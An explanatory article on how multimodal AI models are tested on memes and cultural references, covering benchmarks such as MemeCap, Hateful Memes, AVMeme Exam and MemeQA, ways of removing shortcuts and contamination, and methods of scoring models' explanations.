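# Testing Multimodal Models on Memes and Cultural References

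## What a reader must know to understand a meme

A meme is an image, clip or phrase that people copy, alter and reuse online with a shared meaning. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for any unit of culture that passes from person to person, by analogy with the gene, and Mike Godwin applied it to online communities in 1993. A person can see a meme clearly and still not understand it, because much of its meaning depends on background knowledge, the facts and conventions that a reader needs but can't get from the meme itself. Researchers who show memes to an AI model are testing, among other things, whether the model has that knowledge and can apply it.

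Many image memes start from a template, the reusable part whose usual meaning carries over when somebody writes a new caption. *MemeCap* (Hwang and Shwartz, 2023) describes how people take an image that is already widespread and change its text to give it a new meaning. One familiar template shows the rapper Drake twice, turning away with a raised hand in the upper picture and pointing and smiling in the lower one. People write something they reject beside the first picture and something they prefer beside the second. Nothing in the meme explains this convention. A newcomer could probably guess it from the gestures, but many other templates offer fewer clues.

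### How a model gets from an image to an answer

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4, but a common design among open models from the same period joins a vision model to a language model. MiniGPT4, which Hwang and Shwartz tested, does this with a single connecting layer. The vision model turns the picture into lists of numbers, and the connecting layer converts those into the kind of numbers the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted picture and the prompt (the user's question or instruction), then predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It adds that token to the text and predicts again until the answer is complete.

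The model doesn't look anything up in this procedure, so whatever it adds to the picture and the prompt must come from its training. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the vision version of GPT-4 first learned to predict the next word across a large body of text and images from the internet and licensed sources, and then learned from human trainers' preferences among its answers. A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. If a meme depends on an event after that date, the model cannot know about the event unless the prompt includes the information or the model can search for it.

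### The official with the Oscar

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese and English memes, gives an example of a model describing a picture correctly but misunderstanding the joke. The picture shows an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette, and the model explained it as a joke about political scheming.

The official is Zhuge Liang, and he is mourning Zhou Yu. In *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the classic novel that made the episode famous, the strategist Zhuge Liang goads his rival Zhou Yu until Zhou Yu dies of rage. Zhuge Liang then weeps so movingly at the funeral that the dead man's own side believes him, and the Oscar is for this acting.

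Getting from the picture to the joke takes four things:

- Seeing the content. There is a man in official's robes, and he has a gold statuette in his hand. The model managed this part.
- Identifying the reference, which means naming the person, character, work or event that the meme refers to. The model recognised the Oscar and failed to recognise the man, so identification can succeed for one part of a picture and fail for another.
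- Knowing the relevant background. A name alone is not enough, since Zhuge Liang brings a whole career of stratagems with him and only the funeral matters here. The reader also has to know that Oscars go to actors.
- Connecting all this to the point. A prize for acting, given to a man who weeps at his rival's funeral, means that the grief was a performance. Someone could know both facts and still not put them together.

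The model's answer would be a reasonable guess from someone who did not know the scene, since court robes and a trophy suggest ambition and Zhuge Liang is a schemer. Such a plausible error is awkward for a tester, because anyone who does not recognise the scene will probably find the explanation convincing.

The example leaves out two other kinds of knowledge. One is how a community uses a template or phrase. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a meme whose literal message is that you know the difference between a stack and a heap. Programmers use both words as technical terms, while in everyday speech they describe how somebody has piled things up, so the joke is different. Lolcats, pictures of cats with large captions, changed in a similar way as they spread. They began as an in-joke among computer and gaming communities on the imageboard 4chan. A much wider public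 later used them for general humour and emotional support, by which time the original makers no longer liked them.

A reader must also know what was happening when someone posted the meme. In 2012 the line "my binders full of women exploded" circulated on a frame from the video of the Korean pop song "Gangnam Style". "Binders full of women" was Mitt Romney's phrase, from that year's US presidential debates. People who followed the news that autumn understood the reference, but a reader today may need it explained. Sometimes a meme's meaning depends mostly on the date it was posted. In 2025 some TikTok users called for a "Great Meme Reset" on January 1, 2026, a return to favourites of the 2010s such as Nyan Cat, a flying cartoon cat that trails a rainbow. Someone who posted Nyan Cat that day was probably joining in. A model with a training cutoff in early 2025 could name the cat and recount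 its history without knowing why people were posting it again.

### Early tests, 2012 to 2023

This part is history. The models in it are long out of date, and their scores say little about current ones.

On October 22, 2012, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, published *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, an essay about a single photograph. Eversberg (2024) dates the photograph to August 9, 2010, in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*. It shows President Barack Obama slyly putting his toe on a scale while his trip director, Marvin Nicholson, weighs himself in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. Karpathy (2012) listed what a viewer works out in half a second. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. Obama's foot presses on the scale, so the reading goes up. Nicholson cannot see this, people tend to be sensitive about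 their weight, and the bystanders are laughing at the confusion they expect him to feel. Karpathy contrasted this with the standard tests of the day, such as ImageNet, in which a program picks one label for a whole image.

Karpathy proposed no test, and the photograph is an unusual precursor to meme tests because almost everything on the list is general knowledge about objects and minds. The list includes recognising Obama's face, but Karpathy mentions that the prankster is the president only at the end, as something that makes the scene "maybe even a little more funnier". Karpathy also mistook the locker room for a hallway and still understood the joke. The Oscar meme, by contrast, involves only trivial physics, and understanding it depends entirely on knowing about one man and one funeral. Karpathy doubted that more data and better training tricks would be enough, and suspected that computers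 might need bodies and years of experience in the world. GPT-4 nevertheless came largely from next-token prediction over a great deal of data, the approach Karpathy had doubted.

In 2020 researchers at Facebook AI built a set of 10,000 memes for a competition, described in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). Models had to label each meme as hateful or not. For example, the line "love the way you smell today" is harmless alone but mean over a picture of a skunk. To keep models from relying on the words alone or the picture alone, the researchers also made near-copies of hateful memes where they could, swapping the image or the text to make the meme harmless. On a test set split evenly between the two answers, where guessing gets 50%, the best model reached 69.5% accuracy and people reached 84.7%. A model that read only the text got 62.8%, so adding the picture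 improved accuracy by less than seven points. The competition drew 3,173 participants, and *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry, reports that accuracy still trailed people's by a clear margin.

The challenge probably required less cultural knowledge than its name suggests. For licensing reasons, Kiela and colleagues rebuilt every meme on a stock photograph and discarded any whose meaning they couldn't preserve that way. They would probably have discarded the meme of Zhuge Liang with his Oscar.

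A deeper weakness of labels is that a model can get one right for the wrong reason. If the model with the scheming theory had been asked whether the Oscar picture was a joke and whether it was hateful, it could have correctly answered "yes" and "no" without revealing that it had failed to identify the man. *HumorDB* (2024), a later dataset of funny and unfunny images, included an analysis of attention maps, which show the parts of an image that weigh most in a model's computation. It found that models often correctly classified an image as funny without focusing on the region that made it funny. This is some direct evidence of the problem, although attention maps are an imperfect guide to what a model relies on. An explanation in the model's own words reveals much more about how the model interpreted the image, and researchers could ask for one once models could write fluently about pictures.

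OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) includes several funny images with the model's answers. In one, a bulky connector for old computer monitors is plugged into a phone. Another shows chicken nuggets laid out on a tray like a world map, below a caption about marvelling at pictures of the earth from space. GPT-4 explained that the caption leads the viewer to expect something majestic, but the picture shows something "mundane and silly". These were unscored demonstrations, and they require very different amounts of background knowledge. The nugget meme needs very little, since the caption and picture contain nearly the whole joke. A comic about machine learning needs more. In it, one character proposes elaborate statistical remedies and the other just wants to add layers to the neural network. GPT-4's answer drew on the fact that practitioners regard extra layers as a crude fix that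 often works.

Other researchers soon tested other models on the nugget meme, and the answers revealed problems that a correct "yes, this is a joke" could have hidden. In *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, the model BLIP-2 only repeated the caption, and another answer gave the message as being that even chicken nuggets can be beautiful. In *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), notes from a conference tutorial, the open model LLaVA got the gist but also quoted a punchline in small type at the bottom, which does not appear in the meme as OpenAI printed it.

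MemeCap, from May 2023, made explaining memes a task that models could be scored on. Hwang and Shwartz collected 6,384 memes from Reddit, each with the title of its post. Paid annotators described each picture literally, noted what its elements stood for, and wrote a short statement of what the poster meant. In one meme, titled "one of them is my alt", the cartoon cat Tom shakes hands with two small cats. The poster means that they appreciate their only two followers, one of whom is their own second account. A good answer doesn't mention Tom, because he only stands for the poster.

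Hwang and Shwartz then had students in their laboratory judge explanations of 30 memes, some written by models and some by people. The models scored 36.6 points lower on correctness. The sample is small, but the gap is informative because the models were given the meme's title, its text and a literal description in words, which left them less to work out from the image. On automatic measures of similarity to the human captions, a language model that never received the image did about as well as the best model that did. The models failed mostly in the later steps, though they also ignored elements they had been given and made others up.

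### Why anyone measures this

Content moderation is the most practical reason for models to have the background knowledge that memes require. Kiela and colleagues point out that people cannot inspect every post online, so platforms depend on software to find the harmful ones. Under their definition of hate speech, attacking a terrorist group is not hateful, but equating such a group with an ethnicity is. To apply this rule, a system must be able to tell who is in the picture.

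Assistants that talk with people also need to understand memes. Chandrasekaran (2016) argued that AI systems need to grasp the subtleties of human emotion and expression as they interact more with people, and listed smaller uses, such as cameras that pick the funny moment to take a picture. People now send memes to chatbots much as they send them to friends. An assistant that mistakes mock grief for political intrigue will reply to something the user never meant.

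The objection to testing models on memes that a joke has no single right reading has some force. The meaning of the stack-and-heap meme depends on the forum, and readers in different cultures can disagree about what a meme means. People disagree even on a yes-or-no question. The annotators of the Hateful Memes set reached only what Kiela and colleagues call "moderate" agreement.

But readers agree more than the objection implies. Wang and colleagues had two people explain 150 memes without seeing the reference explanations, which are written by humans and used to score answers. A third person then compared the results. The new explanations fully agreed with the reference for 82.7% of the memes, and for another 15.3% they shared its core reading but differed in detail. They conflicted with the reference for three memes, and the team revised those references. The conditions favoured agreement,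 since the team had chosen memes with an explainable meaning and both readers knew online meme culture well. The result leaves open how far people unfamiliar with that culture would agree. Within these limits, a tester can accept different wordings and shades of a joke and still mark the scheming answer wrong, because it rests on a mistake about who is in the picture.

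## Choosing the memes and removing shortcuts

A test of background knowledge needs memes that people understand in much the same way. It also needs questions that a model can't answer through shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without understanding the meme. For instance, a model might guess from the wording of the question or repeat an explanation that somebody posted online.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over this in *AVMeme Exam*. The test first appeared in January 2026 and consists of 1,032 short sound and video clips, each with one multiple-choice question. They define a meme as any recognisable clip that people reuse for an established purpose, funny or not. The set therefore includes film lines, game sounds, pop songs and Liszt's second Hungarian Rhapsody, which often accompanies cartoon chases.

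### Choosing clips and writing questions

Twenty-seven researchers in audio and language processing spent about three months collecting clips of memes that they recognise and use themselves. They grew up in the United States, China, Japan, India, the Middle East and elsewhere. A program could have gathered popular videos much faster, but view counts don't show which moment of a video people quote or what they mean by it. Someone who uses the clip can explain both, and Jiang and colleagues include a usage note with every entry, along with a transcript, a summary and a date.

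The researchers chose clips that were between one and thirty seconds long, with no more than two from the same video. Listeners had to be able to recognise each clip from the sound alone. The researchers preferred source videos with at least a million views and excluded political, religious and explicit material.

These rules limit what a score can mean. The sound rule excludes still images like the Drake template. The ban on politics excludes much of what a platform's moderators deal with, though it can't have been very strict, since one clip shows a Japanese politician sobbing as he apologizes for misusing public funds. All the contributors were between 22 and 35, and most were doctoral students. A high score is therefore evidence only that a model knows famous, mostly mild memes that educated young adults use.

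Contributors could write any question they liked about a clip. Nine verifiers then checked every entry and, as a last step, sorted the questions into seven types. Where possible, verifiers checked entries that other people had written. This was difficult for languages such as Persian and Telugu, so the original contributors helped to check those entries.

One of the better questions uses a sound effect from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, a heavy thud and a low drone that play when the player's character dies. The question is "Where will you likely be after you hear this sound?" and the options are home, hospital, police office, jail, another world and flight landing. The answer is the hospital, because the game revives dead characters there, which can't be worked out from the sound alone. The wrong options are also well chosen. Someone who worked out that the sound means death but didn't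 know the game might choose "another world". Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose "jail", which might attract someone who remembered that the police can also end a player's run.

### Guessing without the clip

Other questions look much easier to guess. One clip is a dance remix of a line from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the question asks how the meme version changes the mood of the scene. The options are that it makes the scene more tragic, adds a laugh track, turns it into a catchy electronic song, or slows the dialogue down. A person who had never heard the remix would probably choose the electronic song. In another clip, a small girl shouts "Look at all those chickens" at a group of geese or ducks. The right option stands out because it mentions an oddly specific detail, that she is misidentifying the animals.

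Jiang and colleagues told contributors to keep names, titles and other giveaways out of the questions. They then gave three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1) each question and its options without the clip, and told them to guess the answer. Any question that all three got right went back to its writer for revision. After two rounds, all three models still guessed the answers to 186 questions correctly. Removing those questions left a main set of 846.

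Requiring all three models to be right is a sensible precaution against lucky guesses. With four options, one model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, but three guessing models are all correct on only one question in 64, or about 16 of 1,032. The real models did better than random, but if their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been correct on only about 55 questions. They were all correct on 186, so they were probably relying on the same things. Some of these would be real clues in the wording, and another is a habit of choosing the best-known option. For example, when the film composer John Williams appears in a list of composers, models tend to choose him whatever the question is.

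Without the clips, GPT-5.1 scored 40.9% on the full set and 27.9% on the main set. Grok 4 fell from 37.9% to 24.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.7% to 20.4%. These drops follow from the way Jiang and colleagues selected the questions, though they present them as a sign that the main set is a stricter test. GPT-5.1 answered 422 questions correctly on the full set. By definition, these included all 186 of the removed questions, which leaves 236 right answers out of 846, or 27.9%. The drop would have been the same if all 186 had been lucky guesses. The same arithmetic reproduces the other two models' main-set scores to within about a tenth of a point.

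A better check would be to have a fourth model, one not used in the selection, guess at the 846 remaining questions. If it scored close to chance, that would show the filter had worked. The examples that Jiang and colleagues print have three to six options each, so chance is somewhere between 17% and 33%.

The scores of models that did get the clips provide more independent evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, with sound and picture, scored 81.9% on the full set and 80.0% on the main set. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, scored 62.7% and 57.4%. These scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro got roughly 90% of the 186 removed questions right and Qwen3-Omni roughly 87%. The gap between the two models is therefore only about 3 points on the removed questions, compared with more than 22 on the rest. Neither model had helped to select the questions, so this can't be an artefact of the selection. Questions that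 are easy to guess narrow the gap between weak and strong models, which is a good practical reason to remove them.

A tester can also make guessing harder by changing the answer options. Nguyen et al. (2025) found that adding "None of the above" to the questions in MemeQA, another set of multiple-choice questions about memes, made them harder for models. A model can no longer simply pick the least implausible option. This presumably works best if "None of the above" is sometimes the right answer, since a model could otherwise safely ignore it.

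### Answers on the screen and in the name

Video introduces its own shortcuts. One clip in AVMeme Exam plays the Windows error sound, and the question is which operating system makes it. The video shows a Windows screen filling up with error messages, so a model that sees it may be able to answer by recognising Windows, without using the sound.

Verifiers for Jiang and colleagues' project watched every video and recorded whether the picture contained no text, irrelevant text, a transcript of the speech, a title or name, or the answer itself. When the picture contained the answer, models received only the sound. To measure the effect, the researchers restored those pictures for four open models. Judging from the scores, about 117 of the 846 clips were affected. Accuracy on these clips rose by 32 to 46 points. Gemma 3n, a small model from Google, went from 38.5% to 84.6%, which would put it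 level with the best models if the test contained only those clips. Qwen3-Omni went from 49.6% to 81.2%, which raised its score on the whole main set from 57.4% to 61.7%.

Clips that display a title or a name kept their pictures, which probably leaves a smaller shortcut in place. Models were more accurate on those clips than on clips with only a transcript on screen, and they tended to do worst on clips with no text at all. Part of this pattern arises because clips without text are often music or sound effects, which models find harder anyway. But a name alone also helps considerably. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues added the meme's name to the question, and the scores of seven open models rose by about ten points on average. The gains ranged from 7 points to 17, with the largest for Gemma 3n with sound only, which rose from 36.4% to 53.6%.

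The researchers' explanation is that the name lets a model recall what it has read about the meme without recognising anything in the clip. If so, these models know a fair amount about memes that they fail to identify by sight or sound. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much, because the names often include a song title or a character, which is sometimes the answer to the question.

A meme's name can also leak through the file name, as in "rickroll.mp4", so Jiang and colleagues uploaded each clip to the commercial models under a meaningless temporary name. They also shuffled the order of the options. They left out the sentence "This is a meme" because they didn't want to encourage models to treat ordinary videos as memes, even though including it raised most of the open models' scores by a point or two.

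### Results by question type

Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, did best. The table compares its percentage accuracy on the 846 questions with that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni, the strongest open model tested. All three received both sound and picture. Newer models may well score higher.

| Question type | Typical question | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Omni |
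| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio analysis | How did someone process the voice? | 75.6 | 47.7 | 55.6 |
| Language analysis | What does the speaker claim about himself? | 90.3 | 79.6 | 82.4 |
| Contextual inference | Which situation fits the tone? | 80.4 | 66.1 | 58.7 |
| Emotion analysis | What will people feel on first hearing this? | 84.5 | 72.4 | 70.7 |
| Humour and popularity | Why is the clip funny? | 75.3 | 60.0 | 49.4 |
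| Usage and application | When do people use this meme? | 71.0 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| World knowledge | Who performed the original track? | 83.1 | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| All questions | | 80.0 | 63.9 | 57.4 |

All three models do best when the answer is in the spoken words, but they differ on the other question types. Qwen3-Omni's weakest type is world knowledge, at 44.6%, as one might expect if memes were mainly a test of facts. Gemini 3 Pro gets 83.1% on the same questions, and its weakest type is usage, at 71.0%. The percentages imply about 208 questions on world knowledge and 162 on usage, so Gemini 3 Pro's 12-point gap between them is unlikely to be chance. Its four-point gap between usage and humour could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that usage is among its weakest types and clearly behind factual knowledge.

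Models also differ most on factual knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro leads Qwen3-Omni by 38.5 points on world knowledge and 14.5 on usage. It leads the older Gemini by 21 points on world knowledge and about 14 on usage. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the newer Gemini models may have trained on more of the multimedia web, such as YouTube videos and the text attached to them. Size may also matter, since Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and a model of that size probably can't store as many facts as the largest ones. On these questions, the picture raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 11.6 points and Qwen3-Omni's by only 1.8, perhaps because a face or a film set helps only a model that can already recognize it.

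Questions about usage may be harder for models than questions about facts because they require more inference. One question is about "You shall not pass", the wizard Gandalf's line in *The Lord of the Rings*. Many web pages give the speaker and the film, but the model has to choose how a college student might use the line humorously. The options include the spread of flu, a difficult final exam, a project for an art class and a question during a lecture. The intended answer is presumably the exam. To choose it, a model has to know that people use the line to stop somebody from getting through, and then notice that students also "pass" exams. A page about the meme may well provide the first part, but the model has to work out the second. Letting Gemini 3 Pro think for longer didn't help, as its score on usage fell by about a point.

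Some of the lost points may be due to flawed questions, though. In one, the model must pick the "top reason" for the popularity as a meme of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", which people hide behind misleading links as a prank. The intended answer must be that the song appears unexpectedly, but another option is that forums such as 4chan popularised it, and the prank did begin on 4chan. Another question requires the model to choose the funniest thing in a clip. A model can understand the meme and still lose points on questions like these. Human scores for each question type would show how much of the shortfall on usage comes from disputable questions, but Jiang and colleagues group their human results only by how well people knew the clips.

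The categories also overlap more than they appear to in the table. In one question, the model is given a mock-heroic interlude for guitar and kazoo from a Chinese rock song and must say what sort of character would appear when people use it. The answer is a middle-aged man doing mundane tasks. Gemini 3 Pro got it wrong after mistaking the tune for "Shooting Stars", a different song with its own meme. The verifiers filed the question under world knowledge, though it could just as well have gone under usage. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the types as guiding notions.

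Scores also depend on the kind of sound. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.6% on speech, 79.3% on songs, 76.2% on music and 71.1% on sound effects. GPT-4o Audio, a 2025 OpenAI model that had only the sound, showed a much wider gap, with 54.5% on speech and 34.0% on sound effects. A model can transcribe a famous line of dialogue into text that it has probably read many times. A thud from a video game contains no words, so the model has to recognise the sound itself. Tests that consist mainly of quotations will therefore tend to overstate models' abilities.

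### Comparison with people

For a human comparison, Jiang and colleagues recruited 20 people, ten of them native speakers of English and ten of Chinese. All were between 18 and 35, lived in the United States, and frequently used sites such as YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. They answered an average of 37 or 38 questions each in about half an hour, without searching the web or consulting anyone. The clips were either in the participant's own language or had no words. Because no one has seen every famous clip, the researchers first asked participants whether they knew each one and grouped the results by whether they did.

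People did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on clips they knew. Qwen3-Omni did slightly better than an individual person across all the clips, but people did better on the ones they knew. The other open models did worse than people even on clips the people had never seen, which suggests that growing up in a culture helps a person interpret its memes on first sight.

The best models now almost certainly outscore an ordinary individual on this test, even on clips familiar to that person. Gemini 2.5 Flash already matched people on their familiar clips, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on English clips, 16 higher on Chinese clips and 21 higher on clips without words.

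The comparison is still rough. Twenty people answered an average of 37.5 questions each, which makes 750 answers for 750 clips, so only one person answered each clip. If that person was wrong, we can't tell whether the question was bad or the person just didn't know. The 750 clips must also include some of the guessable ones, since fewer than 700 of the 846 in the main set are in English, Chinese or no language. A random internet user is also a modest standard, because a model that beats one may still know less about a given clip than the community of people who use that meme.

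### Memes that a model may have memorised

The checks for guessing and on-screen text can't detect whether a model has already read the answer, as it probably has for many image memes. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet memes, has entries that give a template's meaning and origin and show examples of its use. *A Template Is All You Meme* (2023) turned these entries into a searchable database, so that a model can get the relevant entry along with the meme. A model trained on a large part of the web has probably read many of these entries and may not need the database.

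Finding the right entry takes little understanding. Sherratt and Dethlefs, in *Clustering Internet Memes with Metric Learning and Dynamic Modality Weighting*, trained and evaluated a system on 678,734 memes from Know Your Meme. The system compares images and text to assign each meme to one of the site's categories, and it reached an F1 score of 91% on memes from a different source. (F1 combines the share of a system's assignments that are correct with the share of the right assignments that it finds.) A program that did this and then copied the entry would explain many popular memes decently. A language model could be doing something similar, and its answer would read much like one from a model that had worked out the meme.

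Learning a template from a website isn't necessarily cheating. People look memes up too, and somebody who learned the Drake template that way knows it as well as anyone else. A test should check for this background knowledge, but a good answer also has to explain how the particular caption uses the template. If the test uses an example from the website's entry, the model can repeat somebody else's explanation of the caption as well, and the tester learns very little.

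It is worse still if the model was trained on the test. Gemini 3 Pro came out before AVMeme Exam, so it can't have learned the answers from the published version, but later models may have. Test material also tends to spread once it is public. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that convert video into numbers so that a computer can search it, already reuses AVMeme Exam for the task of finding the video that belongs to a soundtrack. This task doesn't require the questions or answers, but additional copies of the clips make it harder to keep them out of future training data.

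*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), which tests models on queer slang in posts by internet users, used the Data Contamination Quiz to check whether models had memorised the posts. The model sees a post from the dataset among several copies with a few words changed, and has to pick out the original. A model that had not been trained on the post should have little basis for choosing it. Estimated contamination was between 57% and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between about 10% and 17% for two Llama models from Meta, and zero for Qwen3-32B. The researchers treat these figures as preliminary and use them to help interpret differences between the models' scores on the main test.

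The quiz would be easy to adapt for memes by replacing the posts with captions or passages from Know Your Meme. It could give a false positive, since a strong model might pick the original simply because it sounds more natural than the altered copies. It would also miss cases where a model has memorized what an explanation said but not its wording. For a test of understanding, memorized content is a bigger problem than memorized wording.

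Altering the meme itself is a more direct test of whether a model uses the image. If a tester swaps the two pictures in the Drake meme and leaves the text in place, Drake approves of the upper line. A model that relies on the convention "top is bad, bottom is good" instead of the gestures will get the meaning backwards. A similar change could work for the Zhuge Liang meme from MemeBench. If the official holds a chess trophy instead of the Oscar, the joke is no longer about acting, and an explanation that still mentions fake grief probably comes from memory. The near-copies in the Hateful Memes set follow a similar idea.

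It makes sense to score such memes in pairs, giving credit only when a model gets both the original and the altered version right. A model that always recites the standard meaning would get every original right and every altered version wrong. Scored meme by meme, it would get 50%, which looks like partial understanding, but scored in pairs it would get zero. Before the test, people should check the altered memes, since some alterations will just look like mistakes. No one appears to have published such a test on memes, so it is still unclear how much of current models' success is recitation.

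Another remedy is to use obscure memes. AVMeme Exam has few of them, since most of its clips come from videos with more than a million views. A tester could look for memes with no entry on any explanation site and compare the results with those for famous ones. But a lower score on the obscure memes would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the model had been reciting explanations of the famous ones, or just that it had never come across the obscure ones. The altered Drake meme avoids this problem because the model certainly has the relevant knowledge, so the test is only whether it can use it. Testers could also include visual puns as a control. *A Template Is All You Meme* points out that people can understand many puns and jokes without knowing any template, so a model that fails on those has some difficulty other than not knowing templates.

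Counting templates as well as memes is worthwhile, because fifty Drake memes with different captions test one convention fifty times, and a model trained on one entry about the template has an advantage on all of them. The problem is more serious for researchers who train their own classifier, because the same template can easily appear in both the training data and the test. *A Template Is All You Meme* describes a way to split a dataset so that a template and all its variants fall on the same side. Nobody can do this for a model that has already trained on much of the web, but a tester can limit how many memes share a template, much as Jiang and colleagues allowed no more than two clips from any one video.

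## Scoring an explanation

After choosing the memes, a tester has to decide whether the model should give a label, choose among fixed options, or explain the meme in its own words. A program can easily mark labels and choices by comparing them with an answer key. An explanation reveals more about what the model understands, but a person or another model has to judge whether it is right.

### Labels with reasons

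In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models from three families (Aya Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL) whether a meme contained sarcasm, metaphor or some other figurative meaning, and had the models justify each answer. The memes came from three older datasets with human labels.

In labelling memes, the models did little better than a program that answers "yes" every time. Such a program would get an F1 score of 63.4% on the sarcasm set, where people had labelled 696 of the 1,500 memes as sarcastic, and 66.7% on the metaphor set, where half the memes are metaphorical. The eight models scored between 62.6% and 63.5% on sarcasm and between 66.7% and 70.9% on metaphor. In the third set, the largest model of each family also found figurative meaning in nearly all of the 495 memes that had none. These models did better on such memes when they received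 only the picture or only the text, so combining the two seems to encourage a "yes".

Two people then rated the explanations for 90 memes on seven criteria. Most models did worst at conveying what the person who posted the meme meant. In one meme, water spills away before it reaches a glass, representing a failure to take in information. All eight models correctly labelled this a metaphor, so scoring only the label would have given them full marks. But they all missed the spilling and read the meme as being about how people absorb information.

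Scoring against labels can also penalise a sensible reading. Two memes had the official label "not sarcastic", but Gemma 3 27B classified one as sarcastic and Qwen2.5-VL 72B the other. Both raters accepted the models' explanations on all seven criteria. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a minority reading isn't necessarily an error.

An explanation is not a record of how the model reached its label, because the prompt required the model to give the label first. Gemma 3 12B labeled a motivational meme about "planning like a boss" sarcastic, and justified this by contrasting the determined face of the child in the meme with the chaos of real planning. Qwen2.5-VL 72B also labeled it sarcastic, but then wrote that the meme contained no sarcasm.

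### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions can cover the steps between the picture and the label. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) built *MemeQA* from 950 English memes about politics, healthcare and other social topics. Annotators wrote a paragraph on each meme, working from what is visible to what the poster meant. In one meme, the text "Anti-Maskers" appears under a shouting woman and "God" under a cloud-like cat that looks down at her. To see that the meme criticises people who refuse masks, the reader has to know that this template mocks the woman and that Covid-19 is dangerous.

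The 9,031 questions cover seven aspects of such a reading: visual cues, background knowledge, the people targeted, the action and the sentiment towards them, the intermediate conclusions, and the intent. If a model gets the intent wrong, its answers to the other questions about the same meme may help locate the mistake.

Good wrong options were hard to write. Nguyen and colleagues first took most of them from other memes, and the model Qwen2-VL got about 90% of the questions right. They then had another model, Llama 3.1, write new wrong options for every question Qwen2-VL answered correctly, and repeated this until Qwen2-VL's score stopped falling. Ten new annotators then answered the revised questions, and the researchers kept 88% of them. Qwen2-VL averaged 38.1% on the final version, but this is weak evidence of its ability because the researchers had chosen the options to make it fail.

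In 2025, GPT-4o averaged 59.6% and people 81.9%. The gap varied by question type. On questions about a meme's intent, people scored 97.9% and GPT-4o 59.6%. On questions that asked for the relevant background knowledge, people scored 66.7% and GPT-4o 61.1%. Judging from the percentages, that is a difference of three questions out of 54. These questions could have several correct options, and an answer counted only if it included all of them and no others. People probably made mistakes more often because they disagreed about which facts were relevant than because they didn't know the facts.

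A model can also learn the habits of a multiple-choice test. After training on other questions from MemeQA, Qwen2-VL rose from 27.8% to 66.7% on background knowledge, level with people. The training and test memes were different, so it may have learned less about memes than about how the options differ, since people wrote the right ones and Llama wrote many of the wrong ones. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, the trained model's accuracy hardly changed. When it replaced the right answer on a question with one correct option, accuracy fell by 28 points, as if the model was still picking the least implausible option. (GPT-4o's overall average actually rose, to 61.6%, mostly because of questions with several right answers.)

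In *M-QUEST*, De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski (2026) tried to check a model's reasons as well as its answers by pairing questions. One question is about a meme's toxicity, and the other is about something that judgement may rest on, such as the text, the scene or background knowledge. A model gets credit for the pair only if both answers are right. The benchmark has 609 questions about 307 memes from the Hateful Memes set.

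The idea is sound, but the way De Giorgis and colleagues produced the questions makes the results harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL 8B wrote the questions and proposed answers for 1,000 memes, and human reviewers accepted the toxicity question and its answer for only 307. This review would tend to remove memes that the Qwen model had misread. The three Qwen models then scored between 83.8% and 86.4%, while the best of the other five, Pixtral 12B, scored 70.3%. The Qwen models may well be better, but the selection probably helped them. Pixtral's paired score is also higher than its score on the reason questions alone (60.6% versus 54.7%), which seems inconsistent with the rule that both answers must be right.

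Fixed options, even well-made ones, can hint at the punchline and leave out valid readings, as *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) points out. A model that would never have produced fake grief as an explanation of the Zhuge Liang meme might still pick it as the best of four options.

### Comparing a free explanation with a reference

The cheapest way to score a free-text explanation is to have a program measure how similar its text is to a reference explanation. A wrong explanation can still score well, because sentences such as "he is faking his grief" and "he is hiding his grief" have similar wording but different meanings. *MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity scores ranked some small open models above stronger commercial ones, whereas ratings from a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, closely followed people's ratings.

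Ratings can be ambiguous, and raters can disagree. *MemeMind* (2026) includes a test in which two model judges award up to five points each for recognising the characters, understanding the story and understanding the meme. A total of ten could come from a model that recognised the characters and understood the story but missed the joke, or from one that understood the story and the joke but recognised nobody. Raters also have to agree on the difference between a three and a four. In *Order Matters* (2026), a test on Chinese memes with several panels, three people trained on the same scoring guide reached an agreement of only about 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Zhou and colleagues' two raters reached 0.79 on a similar measure, but they had stopped after 15 memes to discuss their differences, and one of them was the paper's first author.

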